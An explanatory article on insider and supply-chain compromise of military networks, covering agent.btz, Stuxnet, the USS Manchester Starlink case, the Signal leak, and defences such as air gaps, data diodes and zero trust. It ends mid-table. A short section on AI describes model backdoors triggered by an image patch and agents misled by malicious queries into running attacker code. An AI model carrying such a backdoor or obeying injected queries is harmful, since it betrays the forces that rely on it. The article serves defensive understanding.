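# Insider and supply-chain compromise of networked military systems and military AI

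## What insiders, entry points and implants are

An insider or supply-chain compromise occurs when malicious code or altered hardware enters a computer system through a person, product or service that the system's owner trusts. The problem is acute for armed forces because software now runs nearly every function of a modern weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, lists examples of these functions, including switching a system on, aiming a missile and supplying a pilot with oxygen. An attacker who reaches that software may be able to read or falsify its data, or disable the weapon at a chosen moment.

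Most public documents on the subject are American, and much of the vocabulary comes from the Pentagon, the US defence department (DoD). The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

### People with access

Pentagon testers classify people by whether they have permission to use a system and whether they can physically reach it. An insider has both permission and physical access, such as a login and a seat at the console. A near-sider can reach the equipment but has no permission to use it; GAO gives the example of a visitor touring a Navy ship. A remote user has neither. A defence that stops one group may not stop another. GAO describes a weapon whose controls satisfactorily kept out remote users but did not stop insiders or near-siders.

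The Pentagon's personnel rules define insiders more broadly. In its current instruction on insider threats, DoD (2024) counts anyone who has or once had permitted access to its information, buildings, networks, staff or other resources. That includes a technician who left last year. It also includes a contractor who logs in from an office off base and never touches the hardware, and who fits none of the testers' three groups. The testers' definition is more useful for working out how code got into a particular machine. The broader one is better for deciding whose accounts to close and whose behaviour to watch.

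Neither definition depends on intent, and the instruction expressly covers people who cause harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Three kinds of insider follow from that:

- A malicious insider means to do damage, out of grievance or for gain, and sometimes works with an outside group.
- A careless insider knows the rule and ignores it. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, gives the examples of letting someone follow through a secure door, losing a storage device and putting off security updates.
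- A deceived insider does what an adversary wants without realising it, typically by opening an infected attachment.

CISA classes opening an infected attachment as an accident, along with mistyping an email address. The difference matters to defenders because, unlike a typo, the attachment comes from an adversary who can keep sending versions of it until somebody opens one. CISA also puts contractors and vendors in a separate category, although a contractor can be malicious, careless or deceived like anyone else. CISA revised its main insider guide in September 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists visitor screening, a near-sider problem, among the additions.

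A lapse is a departure from a security procedure by an authorised person who intends no harm. Carelessness always involves a lapse and deception often does, but a technician who installs an official update that an adversary corrupted at the supplier has followed the procedure. From the outside, these cases can look the same. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when the credentials are genuine, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

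### Networks, keys and entry points

Armed forces divide their networks by classification, which measures how much damage disclosure of the information would do. The US military runs one network for unclassified business (NIPRNet), another for secret material (SIPRNet) and a third for top-secret intelligence (JWICS). Data may pass between them only by controlled routes, such as a cross-domain solution, a device that inspects and limits transfers. Cloud services have a parallel scale of numbered impact levels. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) places the Department of Defense's (DoD's) most sensitive unclassified data at level 5 and its classified networks at levels 6 and 7. DoD requires monitoring of user activity on classified systems, but each part of the department sets the monitoring on unclassified systems according to its own priorities and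 assessment of risk.

Classification ranks networks by secrecy and is a poor guide to how much physical harm a fault could do. GAO found that logistics, personnel and other business systems sometimes share networks with weapons. Some weapons with no network link of their own connect to electrical systems that may connect to the public internet. The connections exist so that commanders can direct the weapons and crews can have a current picture of the battlefield. Many officials told GAO that these links also put the weapons at risk from less protected systems.

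In a civilian case in 2013, attackers entered the network of the US retailer Target through a refrigeration and air-conditioning subcontractor. The payment system had no direct link to the internet, but the attackers reportedly reached it through another system on the same network. A weapon is also vulnerable through the outside systems it relies on for navigation and command, because an attack on one of them can defeat its mission without touching the weapon.

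Communications security, or COMSEC, keeps outsiders from reading the messages that travel over these networks and lets recipients confirm who sent them. Its rules require units to guard cryptographic keys, account for them and replace them on schedule. These keys are the secret values that encryption equipment uses to scramble and unscramble traffic. The rules also restrict people to approved devices and to channels cleared for the kind of information they are sending.

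A COMSEC lapse, such as losing a key or discussing an operation on a personal phone, exposes information and can also help an adversary place an implant. An adversary who holds a valid key may be able to send traffic that the receiving equipment accepts as genuine. GAO describes a related weakness in one weapon system, where internal communications were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them.

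An entry point is any route by which data can get into a system. According to GAO, the Pentagon's operational test office regards every exchange of information as a possible entry point. An air gap, the absence of any link to less trusted networks, removes many entry points, but people can still carry data in on discs or memory sticks. A memory stick infected classified US military networks in 2008. Radio and radar receivers are also entry points, because software has to process whatever signals they pick up.

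Several programme officials told GAO that weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection. OPTEVFOR, the command that tests new naval systems, now makes no exception for systems without one. Its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) requires cyber testing for any Navy acquisition programme that handles digital data, even if it only displays the data.

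### The six stages of a compromise

An implant is malicious code or altered hardware that stays hidden in a system until someone or something uses it. It has to pass through six stages to do harm, although a single event may cover more than one.

1. It gets in. A person, a delivery, an update or a signal brings it across the system's boundary.
2. It runs. Code on a memory stick is inert until a computer executes it, and a malicious attachment waits for someone to open it. An altered chip needs no such help, because it starts when the machine does.
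3. It spreads. The first machine is often not the target, so the implant, or the person controlling it, has to gather passwords and permissions and move on. In one test that GAO reviewed, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. An implant that arrives inside the target component can skip this stage.
4. It stays hidden. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another rebooted the system it was attacking, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.
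5. Something triggers it. The trigger may be a command from outside, a date, or a condition such as the weapon entering a certain mode. GAO notes that an attacker with full access may still wait for an opportune time.
6. It has an effect. It copies data, falsifies them or stops something working. A precise effect on a weapon takes detailed knowledge of that weapon.

GAO uses a shorter sequence (discover, implement, exploit), which begins with the attacker studying the target before anything has crossed the boundary. That study largely determines what an implant can do at the sixth stage. GAO's test results come from weapons under development between 2012 and 2017, with human testers playing the adversary. They show how easy it was to spread and hide in those systems, but not how often a real adversary has completed all six stages.

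One person's lapse can be enough for the first stage and often the second, as when someone plugs in a memory stick and opens a file. A lapse such as a reused password or an account with more rights than its holder needs can also help with the third, but how far the code can spread depends mainly on how engineers laid out the network. The fourth stage usually depends on other people. GAO read several test reports in which system logs had recorded the intrusion but operators had not reviewed them. In another report, the intrusion alarm showed red so constantly that operators had stopped reacting to it.

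A lapse cannot produce the trigger or the effect, which require an adversary who built the implant for a purpose, knows the target, and can either send the implant a command or set in advance the conditions that activate it. An inquiry that identifies only the person with the memory stick has explained two of the six stages. A malicious insider with the right access, however, can choose the machine, install the code, switch off the logging and pick the moment.

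Implants also differ in purpose. One built for espionage copies information and must send it out, which gives the defender some outbound traffic to look for. One built to disrupt or destroy may need no outbound connection if it carries its own trigger. Both can start from the same access. Multiple test teams told the Pentagon that they could change or delete a system's data as well as copy it.

Spying can also help prepare sabotage. GAO cites government and industry reports that advanced adversaries use stolen information to learn about a target and design more damaging attacks. In the US Office of Personnel Management breach disclosed in the mid-2010s, intruders logged in with a contractor's credentials, installed malicious code and stayed for at least 14 months. They took background-check files on 21 million people, which would help any spy service decide which insiders to approach. A defender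 who finds an implant that has only copied files so far cannot rule out that its owner planned further attacks.

### What AI adds

A programmer can read ordinary code and trace what it does. A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, often billions of them, that a computer has adjusted to fit a body of data, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the model will behave in every case. There is also too much training data for people to check by hand.

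An implant can therefore be a model backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives the example of an image-recognition model that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it. Such a backdoor does not fit the six stages well, because it comes in with the training data or the finished model, runs whenever the model runs, does not need to spread, and can be triggered by something a camera sees.

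AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with tools and accounts, in some ways resemble new members of staff. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents built by personnel on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, are authorized to work with its most sensitive unclassified data. Agents can also be deceived, as people can. Smith and Ingram warn that a malicious query can lead an agent with access to a command terminal to run an attacker's code. But the DoD instruction's definition of an insider begins with "any person", so rules written for insiders do not clearly apply to an agent with the same access.

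## How one person's lapse becomes a compromise

### The agent.btz infection

The best-documented case of a memory stick carrying an implant into a military network came to light in 2008, when a program called agent.btz reached the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks. Agent.btz was a worm, a program that copies itself. Any stick plugged into an infected computer picked up a copy and could pass it to the next computer. The fullest account is *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post report based on interviews with two dozen current and former US officials and others who knew of the operation.

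The worm had been on the internet for months when it appeared on the military computers of a NATO government in June 2008. That October, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, noticed a signal from inside SIPRNet, the secret network. It came from the worm, which was trying to contact an outside computer for instructions on which files to take and how to send them. The worm had also infected JWICS, the top-secret network. The analysts could not tell how long it had been there.

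The worm kept signalling for instructions, so the NSA team wrote a program that replied with a command to go dormant. They tried it on a single server first in case it disrupted software that battlefield commanders were using. The test succeeded within a day of the agency's director being alerted. Cleanup took far longer because technicians had to isolate each infected computer, take it offline, clean it and reformat its hard drive. Meanwhile, another NSA unit searched outside the military's networks for new variants. Officials also considered disabling the worm on non-military networks, including some in other countries, but decided that what appeared to be espionage did not justify such an aggressive response.

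The Pentagon banned memory sticks worldwide in November 2008 and did not begin to allow limited use again until February 2010. Many officers in the field objected because they used the sticks to download combat imagery and share after-action reports. New infections tailed off in early 2009, but the whole clean-up took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman (2010) in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. The work was harder because the military knew too little about its own networks. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, recalled asking how many computers were on the network and how they were set up, and still having no answer after a month.

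The infection also hastened the creation of US Cyber Command, which put the defence of military networks and offensive cyber operations under one commander. U.S. Cyber Command (2020) recounts that Defense Secretary Robert Gates took the intrusion as a warning and ordered the new command in 2009. According to Shachtman, though, Pentagon leaders were already considering combining the two before the infection.

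The worm got through the early stages of a compromise easily because Windows' autorun feature started programs on a USB stick automatically, so nobody needed to open a file. It may have failed to contact its controller, because SIPRNet and JWICS had only very thin connections to the public internet. Officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence the worm ever reached its controller or put secret documents in enemy hands. But an officer who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had taken and whether any of it got out.

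There is a technical reason to take that doubt seriously. *Agent.btz*, an analysis by the Russian security firm Kaspersky, explains that when the worm could not send its records of the infected computer and its own activity there over the internet, it saved them on the memory stick. A person could therefore have carried them back out across the air gap without knowing it. Kaspersky also found that Red October, a later espionage program, searched memory sticks for these files.

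### Who carried the stick, and who wrote the code

There are at least four versions of how agent.btz got into US military networks. Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, gave the official one in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, and that the infection began when someone plugged the drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A few weeks later, according to the DoD News article *Lynn*, he told an audience in New York that someone had used a flash drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

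Officials who spoke to Nakashima thought a likely scenario was that a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan, where the most infections occurred, had used a USB stick in an infected computer at an internet café and then in a classified machine. In another popular version, someone left the stick in a military car park for a passer-by to find. Kaspersky repeated that story but could not confirm it.

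Each version implies a different failure. The insider was careless in the café story and was deceived in the car-park story. In the version Lynn gave in New York, the person may have been doing routine work, since many units relied on sticks to move files before the ban. Investigators retrieved thousands of sticks, many of them infected, but never identified the first, so the person who used it may not have broken any rule.

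Lynn's claim about a foreign intelligence agency is also disputed. When Shachtman challenged him, Lynn replied that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" and declined to discuss the forensic evidence. US officials had suspected Russia almost from the start. Some of Nakashima's sources were certain that the worm's makers meant it for the Defense Department.

Later research linked agent.btz to Turla, a spying campaign that some researchers attribute to Russian state services. Turla's tools share some file names with agent.btz and encrypt their logs with the same key. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, lists agent.btz among Turla's tools.

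Several officers who worked on the clean-up were reluctant to blame a hostile government. One told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but added, "But who knows?" Agent.btz was a variant of an older worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007, so it seemed a poor choice for a spy service. Lynn agreed that the worm was not very capable, but thought that made the breach more worrying. Russia called the accusation groundless, and some former officials suspected organised criminals.

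Kaspersky considered the link to Turla too weak to prove common authorship, because the encryption key had been public since 2008 and anyone could have copied it. The worm had also spread far beyond the US military. In 2011 Kaspersky's products detected it on the computers of about 63,000 users in 147 countries. Russia had the most, but Kaspersky is a Russian firm and its customers are likely to be concentrated there.

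The evidence that Russian speakers wrote the worm is stronger than the public evidence that anyone aimed it at the Pentagon. Its wide spread makes an accidental infection plausible, though the attack could still have been deliberate, since a self-copying program can spread beyond its target. An accidental infection would be more troubling for defenders, because it would mean that a worm with no particular target reached a top-secret network.

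### Stuxnet and the contractors

Agent.btz did no known physical damage, but the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no direct internet connection. PCWorld's *First Stuxnet victims were five Iranian industrial automation companies* gives an estimate of up to 1,000 destroyed centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and reports the common belief that the United States and Israel created the worm.

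Symantec dates the earliest known version of Stuxnet to November 2007 at the latest, with development under way as early as November 2005. That version could close valves in the enrichment plant. It spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the software engineers use to program certain industrial controllers. The versions of 2009 and 2010 spread far more aggressively and probably targeted the motors that drive the centrifuges.

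Researchers could trace the later versions because each copy of the worm kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Kaspersky examined more than 2,000 copies and, in *Stuxnet* (2014), identified five Iranian organisations outside the plant as the starting points. Four worked in industrial automation, and the fifth was probably Kala Electric, the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges. The attackers probably expected these companies' staff, equipment or files to cross the air gap in the course of business. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes an analysis that likewise concludes that the attackers avoided the plant's own defences by infecting contractors, who had legitimate access and weaker protection.

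A careless employee with a memory stick probably did not start the 2009 outbreak. According to the file's date stamp, the attackers built the worm on 22 June 2009, and it infected its first computer hours later. Kaspersky reasoned that a stick could hardly have reached the victim in that time, although this depends on the date stamp being accurate. At a company that was probably Kala Electric, separate infections began on three computers on a single day in May 2010. At least two of them appear to have been servers, which makes an email attachment an unlikely cause. Removable drives probably mattered later, because most of the computers used to program the plant's controllers had no network connection.

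The worm's wide spread also led to its discovery. In March 2010 it infected Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan, and a month later it moved from there into what was probably Iran's largest steelmaker. It then spread to thousands of systems within two or three months, and was discovered in June 2010.

Journalists have given two accounts of how the 2007 version reached Natanz. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had recruited an Iranian engineer who posed as a mechanic and helped to bring in the worm by USB stick. Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* summarises that report. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named the carrier as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai. The Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk worked on both investigations, so the 2024 account is better read as a correction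 of the earlier one.

De Volkskrant investigated for two years and spoke to dozens of people, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024), but much remains uncertain. Van Sabben allegedly installed the worm on a water pump, though OODA Loop's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* notes that the exact method is unclear. If the code was the version Symantec analysed, someone still had to get an infected project file onto a computer that engineers used.

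It is also unclear what van Sabben knew. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that the newspaper concluded neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation. He died in a motorcycle crash two years after the sabotage. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes a continuing debate over how much the Dutch services knew and whether they properly informed ministers and parliament.

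From Iran's point of view, van Sabben was a malicious insider if he knew what he was carrying and a deceived one if he did not. In either case, the plant's own staff need not have made a mistake. They may have admitted a contractor with equipment they expected.

### The hidden network on USS Manchester

In 2023, shortly before the US warship Manchester left San Diego for the western Pacific, its senior enlisted sailor, Grisel Marrero, and other chief petty officers installed an unauthorised dish for Starlink, the commercial satellite-internet service. They used this connection to the outside world to text home, check sports scores and stream films. No implant or adversary is known to have been involved. Navy Times' *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi* (2024) reports the findings of the Navy's investigators, who called the arrangement a criminal conspiracy. It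 still counts as a lapse, though a deliberate and carefully hidden one, because nobody appears to have meant to harm the ship.

Every chief on board knew about the network. KPBS's *'Heinous and egregious conduct' among one ship's chiefs in illegal Wi-Fi scheme* (2024) reports that 17 took part. Marrero, who had a background in naval intelligence and a degree with a concentration in information security, controlled the password and typed it into each chief's device herself. When other sailors noticed a network called "STINKY", she renamed it to look like a wireless printer, although the ship had no wireless printers for general use.

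The captain, Commander Colleen Moore, asked Marrero about the rumours several times, and Marrero denied them. Marrero also intercepted a sailor's note about the network from the captain's suggestion box. Moore and her deputies searched the inside of the ship three times but did not find the equipment. During the second search, the supposed printer appeared on their own devices, but they did not pursue it. Moore then told the crew that no secret network existed.

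A civilian who had come aboard to install an approved satellite system reported the dish on 18 August, four months into the deployment. The ship's combat systems officer found out that day but did not tell Moore, who learned of it from another officer six days later. Marrero and another chief then altered the usage records to suggest they had used the network only in port. Marrero confessed on 26 August, and a court-martial later convicted her and reduced her in rank.

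KPBS reports that the investigators found no compromise of the ship or its operations. That finding is only partly reassuring, because the ship's officers had needed an outsider to find a dish on their own deck, and an implant would have been harder to see. The dish's signal was also a risk. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told KPBS that Russia had spoken of developing a radar that could locate Starlink terminals.

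Neither news account describes a link between the Starlink network and the ship's official systems. Such a link would have let an attacker on the internet bypass the ship's approved connections. A sailor's phone could also have carried malicious code from the Starlink network to an official computer if the sailor plugged it in.

### When a leak becomes a way in

The Signal affair of 2025 was a leak with no reported implant. On 15 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to discuss coming air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. He did so in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, had added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg to the group by mistake, according to PBS's *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal*.

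The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a report on the affair in December 2025. Its central finding was that, two to four hours before the strikes, Hegseth had sent the number of crewed US aircraft and their strike times over an unapproved, unsecure network (The Cipher Brief, *Inside the Pentagon IG's Findings on Signalgate*). The report concluded that he "did not comply" with department policy (McBrien 2025, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use*).

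The inspector general also accepted that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the information. Breaking Defense's *Signalgate IG report Hegseth risked harm to mission with texts* (2025) reports that politicians on both sides said the report supported them, and that Hegseth claimed "Total exoneration". The findings are compatible because his authority affects whether he disclosed classified information, but does not change what Houthi forces could have done with the strike times had they seen them.

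According to News From The States, eight officials told investigators that Hegseth had created several other Signal groups in which people allegedly discussed official business. One official said Hegseth had posted the same attack plans in one of them.

In terms of the six stages, the known messages only carried information out. A leak gives an outsider a way in only if the leaked information, such as a password, an encryption key or details of a system's design, helps them get past a barrier. The names and habits of a system's users can also help an attacker write a message that one of them will open. Strike times don't help an attacker get in, and they lose most of their value within hours, although leaking them can get people killed in the meantime.

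A personal phone that holds sensitive conversations can also receive links and files from strangers, and it becomes an entry point if its owner connects it to an official system or uses it to log in. After a leak, an inquiry should therefore find out what the phone has connected to as well as who read the messages. It should also find out which computers any memory sticks were plugged into, since the agent.btz worm could use a stick to enter a computer and to carry away that computer's records.

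### Which barriers failed

The table below omits the Signal affair because no code is known to have crossed a boundary in that case. The Stuxnet column combines the malware's versions, and its first entry is the likely but unconfirmed route.

| Stage | Agent.btz | Stuxnet | USS Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets in | Failed: people moved sticks between less trusted and classified computers | Failed: the plant trusted contractors or their files and equipment | Failed: sailors mounted the dish during a period when the ship did not log such work |
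| Runs | Failed: Windows could start a program on a stick automatically | Failed: engineers' computers opened infected files | No known implant |
| Spreads | Failed: each stick used in an infected computer took a copy onward | Failed: project files and removable drives bridged gaps between networks | No known implant |
| Stays hidden | Failed for an unknown period, until analysts saw the outgoing signal | Failed until June 2010, after the worm had spread beyond its targets | Failed for four months: searches missed the dish |
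| Trigger | Apparently held: officials found no sign that the worm reached its controller | Failed: the worm carried its own attack instructions | No known implant |
| Effect | Apparently held: officials found no evidence of lost secrets | Failed: the worm damaged centrifuges | No known compromise |

### The arithmetic of lapses and barriers

These cases cannot show how often a lapse leads to a compromise, because nobody has counted the lapses that came to nothing. A calculation with invented but plausible numbers can still show which factors matter. Suppose that a system has 2,000 operators and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious lapse, meaning one that gives hostile code a chance to enter. If the operators behave independently, the chance of at least one serious lapse in a year is

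1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86, or about 86%.

About 700 operators would be enough to bring the chance of at least one lapse to 50%. If training made every operator ten times less likely to lapse, the chance for 2,000 operators would still be about 18%. Whoever runs a system of this size should plan for lapses.

A lapse has to get past other barriers before it becomes a compromise. With 2,000 operators and a 0.1% rate, the expected number of serious lapses is two a year. Suppose that three barriers stand in the way, for example a setting that blocks unknown programs, a division between parts of the network and a team that watches for intruders. If each stops 90% of attempts, and they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through:

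2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 compromises a year, or one in 500 years.

Real barriers seldom fail independently. They may run on the same software, or depend on the same administrator. If a shared flaw disables all three barriers 5% of the time, the expected number becomes

(0.05 × 2) + (0.95 × 0.002) ≈ 0.10 compromises a year, or about one in ten years.

That is about 50 times the previous figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. A fourth barrier with the same flaw would leave the result at about 0.10. Halving either the number of lapses or the share of time the flaw is present would reduce it to about 0.05. A fourth barrier that was unaffected by the flaw and stopped 90% of attempts would reduce it to about 0.01.

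The figure of 0.10 is an average over many years, so it doesn't show how compromises cluster. If the flaw is present at random for 5% of lapses, the chance of at least one compromise in a given year is just under 10%. If it is instead present for one whole year in every twenty, that chance falls to about 4.5%, but a year with the flaw would bring two compromises on average. A long-lived flaw can therefore leave a system looking safe for many years.

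All of these inputs are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is the least realistic. On the Manchester the chiefs acted together, so their lapses were not independent. Marrero could also weaken several of the ship's controls at once, because the captain relied on her for answers and she could interfere with the suggestion box and the usage records. At the Pentagon, the shared weakness was a mistaken belief. Lynn admitted in his New York talk that until 2008 "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", which could weaken every defence inside the boundary.

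### When a single lapse is enough

One lapse can start a serious infection if the stick, file or device already carries hostile code and the computer will run it without a further check. The infection spreads widely only if the network also lets it move and nobody notices in time. US classified networks met those conditions in 2008. Even if the worm never delivered any secrets to its makers, one stick may have been enough to cause 14 months of work and a worldwide ban.

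Targeted theft or sabotage also requires a suitable implant and a trigger, which the lapse does not provide. If one independent barrier holds throughout, the lapse remains an incident that staff can contain.

A compromise does not always require a lapse. Stuxnet may have entered Natanz through contractors doing their ordinary jobs, and SolarWinds customers let in malicious code by installing an official update. Perfect discipline among the systems' operators would not have blocked either route.

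## Find and limit every connection

### The inventory

Discipline alone cannot keep hostile code out, so a defender's first task is to list every route by which data enters or leaves the system, permitted or not. Security engineers call these routes, taken together, the attack surface.

The list of connections has to include every exchange of information to meet the Pentagon test office's standard. GAO found in its 2018 study that weapons have a wide variety of interfaces, some of them not obvious. It also cited the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and reported in 2013 that nearly every conceivable component in the department was networked.

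| Route | What crosses it | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Direct network links | Orders, position reports, updates | Links that engineers added for a test and left in place |
| Radio, radar and navigation receivers | Any signal in the right band, including an adversary's | Software that processes a signal before checking who sent it |
| Maintenance laptops | Fault records out, settings and software in | Other networks the laptop has joined |
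| Removable media | Maps, plans, recordings, updates | Phones and cameras that a computer treats as storage |
| Contractor networks | Designs, diagnostic data, remote support | Subcontractors with their own access |
| Power, cooling and logistics systems | Sensor readings, control signals, parts orders | The supporting system's own internet connection |

For each route, the inventory should record the direction and format of the data, who can start an exchange, and which tasks would stop without the link. The last item matters most when deciding what to disconnect, because a link that no task needs can be removed.

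Engineering drawings show only the connections that designers intended, so staff also need to inspect the equipment and record its traffic. They need to do both because a recording misses ports that nobody used while it ran, and an inspection can miss hidden hardware, as happened aboard USS Manchester. Indirect routes, such as a weapon's power supply, are harder to inventory because staff have to trace each connection outward until they reach a boundary where the owner can enforce a filter.

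### Air gaps and one-way links

An air gap leaves an attacker on the internet with no network path for sending commands or receiving stolen files. It fails when people carry data across it, as they did with agent.btz and probably with Stuxnet. It also fails when someone quietly adds a link, for example by using a phone as a modem or leaving a laptop's wireless card switched on.

Operators of an air-gapped system have to move data by hand and wait for updates. Kevin Coggins of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hacking the Supply Chain* (2021) that getting a single patch onto many older systems might take five years, partly because the equipment may have to go back to a depot. Such delays are dangerous because developers usually announce patches publicly, so attackers can learn where unpatched machines are weak. GAO gives the example of the credit-reporting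 company Equifax, which had not applied a patch released in March 2017 when attackers used the flaw in mid-May. An air gap reduces the number of attackers who can reach a system, but it can leave the system weaker against those who do, because patches arrive late and central security staff can't watch the machine.

A data diode is a link that carries traffic in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has a light source and the other has a light detector. Changing the software cannot reverse the flow, because the receiving end has no light source.

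The diode's direction determines what it protects. If it points outward from a ship's engine controls, they can send readings to a maintenance office, and an intruder in that office has no path back to the engine. If it points inward to a secret network, the network can take in weather data from the internet without leaking secrets by the same route, but hostile code can still arrive with the data. An inward diode would not have kept out a worm like agent.btz, though it would have cut the worm off from its controller.

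Most network software expects the receiver to confirm that data has arrived, and a diode makes that impossible. Engineers therefore have to put a relay computer on each side and send extra copies in case some data gets lost. Nobody can repair the engine controls remotely through an outward diode. If staff get tired of these limits and run an ordinary cable alongside the diode, they have a two-way connection again.

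### Filters for files and memory sticks

When data has to move both ways between networks of different classification, a cross-domain solution checks each message against a set of rules. For a position report, the rules might require a fixed number of fields, each within a set range. Documents are harder to check because they can contain images, scripts and other files. A strict filter extracts the permitted content and builds a new file from it. A person may also have to approve transfers out of the more highly classified network.

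Lieutenant General Paul Stanton heads the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks. According to Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, he described a way to limit connections on the battlefield. A corps commander could choose to accept risky data within the corps's own area, but anything moving from there into the rest of SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, would have to pass through a security appliance. This would let the commander move quickly without passing the risk on to other units.

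Operators lose time whenever a filter rejects a legitimate file or holds one for review, and they lose information when it removes something useful. The filter can also fail in at least three ways. A malformed file may exploit a flaw in the filter's own software. An attacker may use a new method that its rules don't cover; GAO makes the same point about firewalls, which can block traffic from one country but not an attacker who appears to be somewhere else. Finally, the filter may let through a false message because it is correctly formatted.

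Memory sticks need a separate control because they bypass network filters. One option is a scanning kiosk, an isolated computer that checks each stick with one or more malware scanners. The safer kind then copies approved files to a second stick that never leaves the protected area. Kiosks miss malicious code that their scanners do not recognise. Adding scanners helps less than might be expected, because scanner makers share samples of known malware and may all lack the same new one. A compromised kiosk could also infect every stick that passes through it.

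The kiosk also works only if people use it. If a unit brings in 40 sticks a day and each scan takes six minutes, the kiosk is busy for four hours, and a crew in a hurry has a reason to skip the queue. Administrators can remove that choice by blocking ports, either by setting computers to accept only listed devices or by fitting physical locks to the sockets. The software method can fail because a malicious device can copy the identity of an approved one, or present itself as a keyboard and type commands. Locks fail when the socket is also needed for a mouse or a maintenance tool.

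### Segmentation

Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. On an undivided network of 20 computers, each can try to reach the other 19, which makes 190 possible pairs. Splitting the network into four separate groups of five reduces this to 40 pairs. Joining the groups in a chain with three permitted connections raises the total to 43, and an intruder who compromises one computer can, in most cases, directly reach only four others.

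That intruder may still reach all 20 by moving from group to group, but the division gives defenders a small number of crossings where they can filter traffic and watch for trouble. The retailer Target's payment system lacked effective separation of this kind in 2013.

Segmentation fails when the parts share something that crosses every boundary, such as an administrator's password or the server that distributes updates. It also weakens over time, because new tasks bring requests for more exceptions and few people ask to have old ones removed. When a mission changes, segmentation can separate operators from data they need.

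### Zero trust

The controls above mostly protect boundaries. Under zero trust, defenders assume that an adversary is already inside. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 review of civilian agencies, describes the central principle of zero trust as verifying everything that tries to access an organisation's systems and services.

When a logistics officer asks to open a parts database under such a design, the system checks the officer's identity and the condition of the laptop. If policy allows the request, the system opens only that database and keeps checking during the session. A stolen password should be much less useful to an intruder, because it will not pass the device check by itself and even a successful login opens only a small part of the network.

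Running these controls takes trained people. Stanton said at a November 2026 conference that configuring the firewalls, enforcement points and small network segments was "non-trivial". He called it "a dream" to expect a combatant command, one of the US military's main operational headquarters, to run such a system in a fight without training. The checks can also shut out legitimate users if jamming or damage cuts the link to the service that verifies them, so deployed units need a local way to keep working.

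Intruders reportedly breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud-computing platform, despite its zero-trust architecture. According to *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026), contractors reportedly discovered the breach earlier in the year while patching a vulnerability. One source said that the intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which administrators use to configure the rest of the platform. The Pentagon has not officially confirmed the attack. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reports that the breach could jeopardise a vast amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data.

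The source's account of Cloud One suggests that the software enforcing zero-trust checks can have flaws, and that an intruder who controls it may be able to rewrite the policy. Zero trust is also weak against an insider who misuses access the policy allows, or an approved program that contains an implant. John Kindervag, who devised the zero-trust model and now works for the security company Illumio, told Bernstein that when a zero-trust system fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process", though he was not speaking specifically about Cloud One. On that view, no breach could be evidence against the model, because every breach would be treated as a failure to apply it properly.

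### The Pentagon's deadlines

The Pentagon published its first zero-trust strategy in 2022 and has since divided the work into a minimum "target" level and an "advanced" level. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) gives the requirements as they stood in December 2025.

| Type of system | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 91 outcomes by the end of fiscal 2027 | 61 more by fiscal 2032 |
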